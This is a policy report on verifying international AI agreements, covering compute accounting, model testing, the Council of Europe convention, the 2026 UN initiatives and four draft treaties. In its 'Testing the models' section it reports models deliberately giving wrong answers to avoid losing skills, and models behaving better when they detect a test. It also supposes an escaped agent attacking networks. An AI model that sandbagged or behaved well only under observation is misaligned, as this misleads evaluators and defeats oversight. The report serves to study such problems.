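Suppose a company declares that it spent March training one model and serving customers with another. Devices attached to the network cables have recorded the data passing between the chips. The company submits its training code and data to a separate, secure computing cluster that both governments have examined. This cluster repeats a random sample of the declared work and compares the results with the recorded data. Power meters show whether the site used more electricity than the declared work required. If the company left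 a training run out of its declaration, it would have to explain the computing time that run used.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes only 1% of what 100,000 chips can do in 29 days. If inspectors could account for the chips' work only to within 5%, the company could hide five such runs in the error. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem accounting for plutonium at large plants.

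This kind of checking is at the prototype stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which repeats declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a whole data centre, so that neither side has to trust the individual chips. None of these tests is close to the size of a frontier training run.

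Some recent chips have built-in security features that can prove which software they ran without revealing the data. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this is already possible on a limited scale for work that isn't very sensitive. For the most sensitive work, a system that rival governments would trust may take a few years of intense effort to build.

Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around both the chips' own features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today. They think governments could do so after five years of serious work, even if algorithms improve quickly and developers can spread a training run over many small sites.

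These methods also cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers could develop a better algorithm in a small, secret data centre. Inspectors could still stop a company from using that algorithm at the largest monitored sites, where it would make the most difference.

People may notice violations that the equipment misses. Governments could already set up protected channels for whistleblowers and interview employees, since neither requires new technology. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate checks that could each expose a violation, but nobody knows how well they would work. That depends on how many employees know about the violation and how loyal they are. Scientists are much less likely to come forward in a country that imprisons people for leaking secrets.

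### Testing the models

Companies and government institutes already test models before release. They might ask a model to break into a practice computer network or answer questions about dangerous viruses, then compare its performance with an expert's. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it if the testers asked in the wrong way or gave it too little time.

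A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In 2024 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, let several models read that their developer would remove some of their skills if they scored high in arithmetic, and some of them then gave more wrong answers. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI found that models broke rules less often when they were aware of being tested. Inspectors who rely on a model's good behaviour during a test could therefore approve one that behaves worse afterwards. Testers can make their tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test, but neither approach is reliable yet.

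The European Union has the broadest legal powers in this area. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, take it off the European market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers cover American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but not models that foreign governments keep for their own use.

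A testing body also needs enough staff to use its legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that would make tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, mandatory before a model's release. Under this framework, CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A treaty with similar terms would require tests but could not stop a dangerous release.

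Audits cover more than tests because auditors can examine a company's security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. Companies already commission audits, but the standards are new and the company often decides what the auditor may see. Evaluators who work inside a company could follow a model throughout its development. Some developers have promised to admit them, though this practice is new and voluntary. These evaluators would see the company's most valuable work, unlike the American inspectors at the Soviet missile factory, who stayed outside its gate.

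Inspectors would also be hard to hire. Those at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The companies being inspected would want to hire the people an international inspectorate trained.

Some places already require incident reports, which can reveal dangers that tests missed. But governments have to agree on what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable attack. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that reports written by developers cannot replace outside checks.

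Whatever tests a treaty required, inspectors would have to check that the model a company runs is the one they tested. They could calculate a digital fingerprint from the tested model's files and compare it with records from the data centre. Amodo lists such a match among the claims it wants to make provable. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Tsinghua University commentary by Dong, says that cryptography can already prove such things without revealing anything about a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The mathematics may allow this, but the equipment for using it between rival governments is still in trials.

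### Assurance and exposure

Nearly all these methods would also reveal things unrelated to the treaty. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work War on the Rocks summarises, think this is why arms control is so rare. A government needs to see enough of its rival's activity to judge compliance, but the same access may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. If the access one government needs would endanger the other, they cannot make a deal. This problem is worst where satellites aren't enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and prohibited work happen side by side.

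To explain why some technologies are harder to verify than others, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how closely the technology is tied to ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy on both counts, biotechnology is hard on both, and advanced computing lies somewhere in between. A large cluster is easy to see, but it may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and weapons designers in the same week.

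An article in War on the Rocks describes how verification might work in a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a threshold and let the other monitor it. The agreement would not cap declared runs. A joint secretariat would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request managed access if the two didn't match. The governments would also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

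Both countries would give up less under this than under a cap, since each loses only the chance to surprise the other. But it works only if neither expects a small lead in AI to become permanent, because a government that thought it was about to gain a lasting advantage would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

Even narrow records, such as regular totals of chip use, might show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, and gaps in them could show which data centres are unreliable. The other government could store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. Better analysis helps inspectors catch violations but also learn secrets, so technical progress doesn't necessarily make agreement easier. An article in War on the Rocks calls for a system in which the inspected state can check exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. It is still unknown whether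 anyone could build one that works against a hostile government.

According to Lawfare, cryptography can let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct. The program might report only whether any training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, which would reveal much less than a full record. But the result is only as reliable as the data, so the other government still needs some way to know that the records are complete.

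*Treaty-Following AI* makes the more speculative proposal that governments build AI agents that obey their users but refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty. If a government could prove that its military or cyber agents worked like this, its rivals would have less need to monitor its instructions to them. The proposal concerns how governments use agents, so it would not replace checks on secret training runs. It also depends on solving technical, legal and political problems, including how an agent should interpret a disputed clause. Rivals would have to confirm that the government really uses the treaty-following agents and hasn't kept a different version for emergencies, which would require the same tests and records that inspectors cannot yet fully trust.

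### Who would do the checking

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University compared 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many parties used an international body nearly half the time. These bodies relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other did.

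One proposal would create a new AI organisation to constantly monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres routinely, and others if something looked wrong or a government asked. An inspection would follow automatically if the monitoring data crossed a set limit. That would avoid the problem with the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections, which no government has ever been willing to request.

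The limit that automatically triggers an inspection would be difficult to set. If it were low, inspectors would visit many innocent sites, because a new cryptocurrency mine or a popular AI product could cause a sudden rise in electricity use. If it were high, they would miss smaller clusters. Much of the data would also come from the governments under inspection. The treaty figures show how often negotiators chose each arrangement, not how well it worked. For a treaty between only the United States and China, the same figures would suggest that the two countries inspect each other.

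### What a treaty could require now

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines what the United States and China could verify together. The researchers distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and recommend combining them. They want governments to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that someone can check, and they acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity. The table sorts possible treaty requirements by when they could start.

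| Possible requirement | When it could start | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and large data centres, and let inspectors count them | Now | Agreement on access, and a first inventory |
| Leave other countries' satellites alone and share electricity data for large sites | Now | Rules for sharing the data |
| Test models before release, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Now | Common tests and definitions |
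| Fit new chips with remote location checks | After trials | A full-scale system, with servers that all parties trust |
| Keep records that prove how chips were used | After several years of research | Tamper-resistant equipment that survives serious attempts to defeat it |
| Prove that no small secret data centre exists | Unknown | A method that works |
| Prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Unknown | A method that works |

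A treaty could also set deadlines for the research. For example, it could require each party to provide a computing cluster for trials within a year, and to let the other parties' engineers try to defeat the verification equipment.

If Harack and colleagues are right, reliable records of chip use will take about five years of serious work. If the compute needed for a given model keeps halving every eight months, about 550 of today's chips could by then do what 100,000 do now. Inspectors would have little chance of finding a site that small from outside. They would have to rely on records of where chips went after leaving the factory, and every year without a register adds more untracked chips.

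## What governments have agreed and proposed on AI, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty deals with human rights and does not cover military AI or most research on unreleased models. It does not provide for a register of chips or for inspections. In late 2026 several governments and the UN secretary-general called for something closer to a safety treaty, but nobody appears to have a mandate to negotiate one.

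### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its members spent two years drafting the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Governments began signing the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

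Most of the general obligations in the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) require a party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards some aim, much like the "appropriate measures" of the ozone convention. Under Article 4, the measures must ensure that AI is developed and used in ways consistent with human rights. Article 5 is weaker because its measures need only "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine courts and other democratic institutions, so a government whose measures fail can argue that it tried. Later articles also require measures on transparency, discrimination and privacy. People whose rights an AI system has violated must also be able to complain to an authority.

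Article 16 comes closest to addressing AI safety. Each party must have measures to identify and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. "Where appropriate", these measures must require tests before a system's first use and after significant changes to it. Each party decides for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, and must consider whether to ban or suspend them. The article sets no compute threshold and does not list dangerous abilities to test for.

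The convention follows the first of the four designs, which sets duties now and may add protocols later. Its preamble mentions that "further instruments" may supplement it. Unlike the ozone convention, it has no procedure for adopting protocols, and its parties only have to consult periodically about "possible supplementation". The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment, and every party must then accept it, so any party can block it.

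### What the convention leaves out

Article 3 excludes from the convention most of what a safety treaty would cover. It exempts national defence entirely. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

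In the earlier example, a rival government suspects that developers are secretly training a model in a new data centre. If the army runs the site, it is a matter of national defence. If an intelligence agency runs it, the host government can cite national security. If an ordinary company runs it, the model is probably exempt until its release because it is still in development. The rival would have almost no grounds for complaint, even if its suspicions were correct.

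Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption" and points out that it covers any activity concerning national security, whoever carries it out. A company that trains a model for an intelligence service could therefore be exempt, as the service itself could. "Blanket" is a little strong, because international law still applies to these activities, but no outsider has the right to check whether a government is following it. The convention allows almost no reservations, but its exemptions are so wide that governments have little need for them.

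One duty does extend to unreleased systems. The parties must exchange information "as appropriate" about serious risks to human rights and democracy, including risks that arise in research. A government could use this clause to warn others about a dangerous experiment, but it decides for itself when a warning is appropriate.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party can either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three declarations of this choice. Norway chose to apply the obligations to companies. The EU did the same for companies that sell or use AI in its territory, and will rely mainly on its own AI Act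 to apply them. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without specifying any. Since private companies develop most frontier models, the convention's effect on frontier AI depends largely on this choice. The convention was never meant to regulate the industry as such, and the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that it does not expressly cover the economic and market aspects of AI.

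### Reports without inspectors

Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public authorities and companies. A conference of the parties chooses the format of the reports. It can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but no article lets it audit a report, send inspectors or penalise anyone.

Article 26 of the AI convention requires each party to have at least one independent domestic body with the powers, staff and money to oversee compliance. Such a body might deal well with a ministry that buys a discriminatory welfare program. It is much less useful when the government itself wants to break the rules, because the government sets its budget and can keep secrets from it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states also keep their own nuclear accounts, but international inspectors check them, and the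 AI convention has no equivalent check.

The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel (Council of Europe, 2026). It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of which must be members of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify (*Recent Changes for Treaties*, October 2026). The November edition listed no further ratifications as of 9 November.

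The convention is therefore not in force. It needs three more ratifications, including at least two from member states. If all three came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. None of the three has to come from a country with a frontier AI company, so the convention could enter into force without the United States.

Because China did not take part in drafting the convention, it can join only by invitation once the convention is in force. Every party must agree to the invitation.

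### Singapore's proposal

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". In *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, Garekar (2026) likens the proposal to the UN climate convention.

Balakrishnan worried about people losing control of autonomous systems, rogue actors using AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and economic, social and political upheaval. The first two are close to what most drafters of AI safety treaties worry about, and the Council of Europe convention hardly addresses them. But he thought it "too late to call for a halt" because of superpower rivalry and the money companies stand to make. He wanted rigorous tests before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways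 for people to step in when a system goes wrong. These rules might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but they would not stop it from training one.

Balakrishnan also suggested that AI may need an international institution that performs only "some of the functions" of two existing ones, the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* describes the first as setting technical standards and the second as conducting verification. He may have had inspections in mind, or only standards. The sentence that Garekar quotes is about "setting common technical standards", and neither CNA nor Garekar reports any proposal to inspect data centres or limit compute.

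He suggested starting with scientific cooperation, since governments do not trust each other enough for much more. They could build a shared understanding of what AI can do, develop comparable tests, and report serious incidents quickly across borders. This work would be useful whichever treaty design negotiators chose later. Inspectors cannot apply a test that governments have not agreed on, and the chemical weapons negotiators developed and tried out their methods years before they had a treaty.

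After the speech, Balakrishnan told reporters it was too early to conclude that a convention was necessary. Singapore has offered no draft and has asked only that the idea be explored. Its use of the term "framework convention" suggests the first design, but the comparison with the nuclear agency means the second is also possible. Under the second design, states must conclude inspection agreements by a deadline, so governments would first have to set up an agency for AI.

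Balakrishnan insisted that any arrangement should give all countries a meaningful role, not just those with the best models or the most money. For reforming international institutions in general, he favoured flexible coalitions that start without everyone and let others join later, and cited two Asia-Pacific trade agreements as examples. A coalition could finish an AI convention faster than the whole UN, but a convention among small and medium-sized countries, however well written, could still have few frontier developers to apply to.

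### Calls for binding oversight

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, also asked the General Assembly for a common legal framework for AI. Finland and Norway went further that week, leading a declaration that called for binding international government oversight of frontier models instead of self-regulation by the companies. Garekar reported that more than 20 countries, including Singapore, and the EU had signed it. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission supported it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. About 160 other UN members had not backed it.

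The declaration is not binding, but its demand for binding oversight matters for the order in which a treaty settles duties and checks. If its supporters mean the demand literally, they would need checks in the treaty itself, or at least a deadline for agreeing on them, not just general duties and a vague hope of later protocols. "Oversight" could mean that international inspectors visit developers, or that each government supervises its own companies under common rules. The second would be far easier to agree on but would do little to reassure a rival government.

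President Emmanuel Macron of France has a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security. He said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get market access. That condition is the nearest thing in recent AI diplomacy to the ozone protocol's trade rules. It could put pressure on American companies even if their government refused to sign anything, because they want European customers. It would not affect a model that a government builds only for its own use.

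### The Bridgetown summit

The United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Head Topics reported beforehand that the organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, Chinese experts, company leaders and the heads of AI safety institutes. The United States was sending a senior diplomat. Military AI was not on the agenda, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome.

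António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called at the summit for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted governments to develop it "within the next year" and to back it with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. When he spoke to reporters at the end of the day, he asked governments only to "begin discussions".

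Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to carry these out. A treaty on model oversight might cover much the same list, but Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. He said countries would use it to build their own safety systems. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* also reported that the summit did not aim for binding rules.

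This makes the promised oversight rather uncertain. Unless they are backed by a treaty or national law, independent evaluators can examine a model only with its developer's permission. They might still do useful work, because some developers have already promised to give outsiders access. But developers and governments with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer for evaluation.

The summit also addressed a problem that most proposals for AI inspections ignore, which is that many governments could not test a frontier model or investigate a serious incident even if a treaty required it. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to digital incidents, while low-income countries have six. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted countries to be able to test AI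 in their local conditions, and that he had proposed a global fund to help them build their skills. The ozone protocol's fund gave similar help to industries in developing countries.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, and whether her government should have an "off button" to cut access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both. Small countries could impose such conditions on companies without waiting for a treaty, but Barbados's button would not stop a model from running in other countries.

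Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. He intends to recommend that his successor give particular attention to controlling AI, but the successor will have to decide whether to keep to the one-year deadline.

### The United States and China

Guterres warned in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. He presumably meant the United States and China. Their governments have started to talk to each other about AI but have not agreed on any limits or checks.

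After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The two sides planned another exchange by November. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump, Xi and President Putin signed a symbolic peace declaration but reached no arms control deal, according to Head Topics.

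An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese computer networks, American officials could tell Beijing at once that nobody had ordered the attack. The two countries' militaries want to be able to call each other in a crisis for similar reasons. But each government chooses what to report, and Chinese officials would have to take the American explanation on trust. The channel is therefore not a form of verification, although officials who use it regularly may find it easier to discuss verification later.

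Balakrishnan called the relationship between the two countries a "truce". He thought their leaders and senior officials would have to keep meeting to build trust slowly before they could deal with their hardest disagreements.

American policy on international AI rules has changed since 2024. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024. A year later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. At home, Trump has preferred voluntary promises. Leading AI companies accepted a voluntary safety code at the White House in September 2026, and the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration asks for roughly what his administration has refused.

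A government that opposes a UN inspectorate can still accept inspections by a single rival, like those under New START. Trump has wanted a nuclear treaty that includes China, and has spoken in favour of verifying the ban on biological weapons. A US–China agreement to declare large training runs would fit his stated views better than a global agency, but a cap on training would be hard to reconcile with his promise not to hold AI back.

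China's official position is much more favourable to the United Nations. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, China supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI and called for a risk-based testing system. Its action plan of July 2025 again gave the UN a central role. This support remains general, since neither document specifies whom an institution would inspect or proposes letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. The initiative also emphasises national sovereignty.

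The initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain, language plainly aimed at American restrictions on chip exports. The dispute over chips could cause trouble in negotiations, as export controls did in the talks on biological weapons, but it could also help. Many countries accepted nuclear inspections partly because they wanted foreign reactors, and China might accept some checks on its data centres in exchange for better access to advanced chips. The United States would first have to be willing to allow the sales, and American officials would worry that the chips could end up in a military project.

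China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in July 2025, and his government suggested Shanghai for the headquarters. Chinese officials said the organisation would help developing countries share in the benefits of AI and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. This work is more like that of the International Telecommunication Union than nuclear inspection. Members could give the organisation inspectors later, but the American government would be unlikely to let a body based in Shanghai inspect its companies' data centres.

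### No mandate to negotiate

A UN treaty often begins with a General Assembly resolution that sets up a negotiating committee and defines its scope. The Assembly did this for the climate convention in December 1990, and governments adopted the text about 17 months later. No such committee appears to exist for an AI safety treaty. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and governments exchange views at its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither body has the job of drafting a treaty.

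Governments' interest in AI has grown. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

| Initiative | Status in late November 2026 | Who would check | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|
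| Council of Europe convention | Binding treaty, not yet in force | Each party, which reports on itself | Duties now, protocols perhaps later |
| Singapore's UN convention | An idea to explore | Undecided | Probably duties now, with protocols or an agency later |
| Finnish and Norwegian declaration | Political declaration | Governments, under binding international oversight | Any design that guarantees verification |
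| UN risk management framework | Proposal, not a treaty | Independent evaluators, with no legal right of access so far | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks between two governments | Nobody | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese proposal of 2025 | Nobody, as first described | None |

The General Assembly could create a negotiating committee by majority vote, even if the United States voted against it. The wording of the committee's mandate would matter. The mandate for the biological weapons protocol left verification optional, and negotiators were still disputing the word two years later. A mandate for "independent and credible oversight" of AI would likely lead to the same dispute if it didn't specify who may enter a data centre or examine a model.

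## Four draft AI treaties compared

Researchers have written draft treaties that a negotiating committee could start from. The four compared here would all have governments restrict the most dangerous AI development. They differ most on who may enter a data centre and how soon.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, outlines a general treaty with a separate protocol on safety. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty of 14 articles with a fixed limit on training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the earlier proposals and lists the provisions of a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which large models must pass audits.

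Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the longest and strictest draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, building such an AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe.

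Miotti and the MIRI team wrote their drafts as treaty articles. The other two texts are outlines, so if one lacks a deadline, its authors may simply have left that to negotiators.

| | CIGI outline | Compute cap treaty | Conditional treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core duty | Allow no AI system with an unacceptable risk | Ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations | Audit models above a threshold and pause dangerous ones | Do not build superintelligence or train models with more than 10²⁴ operations |
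| Where verification sits | In the safety protocol | Reporting in the treaty, inspections in a later protocol | In the treaty, without procedures | In the articles, with some details in annexes |
| Who inspects | A new agency and accredited national bodies | An agency that states still have to negotiate | Government safety institutes, private auditors and perhaps an international body | Mainly American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body |
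| Who changes the limits | A political council | An annual conference, later the agency | The safety institutes | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| What it takes to start | Not specified | Two ratifications, then 60 days | Not specified, but needs the United States and China to be effective | Needs the United States and China to be viable |
| Response to violations | Sanctions by the council | Reports to the UN Security Council | The state responsible pauses the model | Sanctions, then possibly action to disrupt the project |

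### What the drafts would forbid

The general treaty in the CIGI outline would state an objective and some principles and set up a conference of the parties, but would not forbid anything by itself. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing the benefits of AI to its military use. They want governments to start with safety because they think AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years.

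The safety protocol sorts AI systems by risk instead of compute. Systems with a negligible risk of global catastrophe need no common rules. If the risk is manageable, developers and users need a licence that meets global standards. If it is higher but still tolerable, only a joint international laboratory may build the system, so that companies and countries do not neglect safety to beat each other. Nobody may build a system with an unacceptable risk until better safety methods exist.

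Governments would decide how much risk to accept, perhaps by comparison with nuclear plants, where the yearly chance of severe core damage typically must stay below one in 10,000. Nobody can reliably calculate such a figure for an AI model. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators act on the most cautious reasonable estimate, which would also give developers a reason to improve the science.

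The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses a single compute threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a number for it. Government AI safety institutes would test any model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. Private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the responsible government would have to make sure development paused. A developer that passed every audit could train a model of any size. Unlike the CIGI outline, this draft has no special rule for an international laboratory.

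Miotti's draft sets a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations on training compute. States must prohibit anyone, including their armed forces, from developing, possessing or using a system above that limit. The draft also bans AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks, however little compute it took to train. It contains no test for human-level performance, so governments could argue over whether an existing model already qualifies.

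The ban on possession would also be hard to enforce now. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and developers have published many of these for anyone to download. The MIRI agreement therefore lets people keep using old models and limits only further training.

The compute cap treaty requires governments to regulate domestic developers whose training runs use between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations, for example through outside audits. A single H100 chip would reach the lower figure in only 29 days at the speed and utilisation in the earlier training example. The treaty counts 32-bit operations, which would take the chip longer, but the rule would still apply to many university projects.

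The MIRI agreement also bans training above 10²⁴ operations and adds several other limits. Its first article forbids parties from building superintelligence or permitting activities that "materially advance" towards it. Since nobody knows how much training superintelligence would take, the agreement relies on numerical limits and treats any unauthorised breach of them as an attempt to build it.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
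|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | More than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any smaller training run | More than 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance |
| Keeping chips together or networking them | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

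Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, they need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. Hobbyists are unlikely to break the rules by accident, and a group with sixteen unmonitored chips would struggle to train a banned new model. The limit on retraining old models is easier to evade, because sixteen chips reach 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues think the permitted number of chips might have to fall to eight, but this would only double the time.

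Some companies had already exceeded the main limit when Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. As a precedent for a limit below existing levels, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

A fixed limit also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, 10²⁴ operations achieved as much in late 2025 as 9 × 10²⁴ did two years earlier, when Miotti proposed the same limit.

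The MIRI agreement therefore also restricts research on much better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of many of them. They admit that a handful of people using ordinary computers to work on a completely different kind of AI might escape notice.

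### Who inspects, and who decides

Under the CIGI safety protocol, a new agency would set licensing standards, accredit the national bodies that license and audit developers, and monitor whether states comply. States would have to cooperate fully with verification. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving such institutions out of the general treaty so that governments can agree on it quickly. A state that joined only the general treaty would not have to admit inspectors.

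The compute cap treaty requires states to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, but it sets no minimum size and no deadline. It does not yet give anyone the right to inspect them. Parties promise to negotiate in good faith on an agency and a protocol for admitting independent evaluators. Miotti drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and this promise resembles that treaty's vague article on disarmament. Its inspection article, which sets an 18-month deadline, would have been a better model.

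The conditional treaty relies heavily on national safety institutes. Scholefield and colleagues note that secrecy rules may limit an institute's full access to models developed in its own country. Other institutes would then have to accept its results. This may work between Britain and the United States, whose institutes have tested models together, but it would require much trust between the United States and China. In early 2025 China had no official safety institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The draft suggests that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between governments.

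The MIRI agreement gives most of the power to the United States and China. They are the first members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can add members. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates verification, and either country can veto its decisions. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every party must move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and register them by type, number and location. Each party must update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

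Declared facilities are under continuous monitoring, which may include resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and reruns of declared work. If the technical body decides these methods cannot rule out forbidden training, the owner has to switch the chips off. This rule matters because many of the methods are still prototypes, and under the other drafts a company could keep its chips running while engineers worked on better equipment.

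Smaller countries would give up a lot of control. A French company that wanted to train a model using 10²³ operations would have to show the technical body all its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned to those two governments. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, but a company could reasonably fear that its methods would reach American or Chinese competitors. Scher and colleagues reply that these two countries lead in AI, so an agreement has to reflect their power, and that a small council can act faster.

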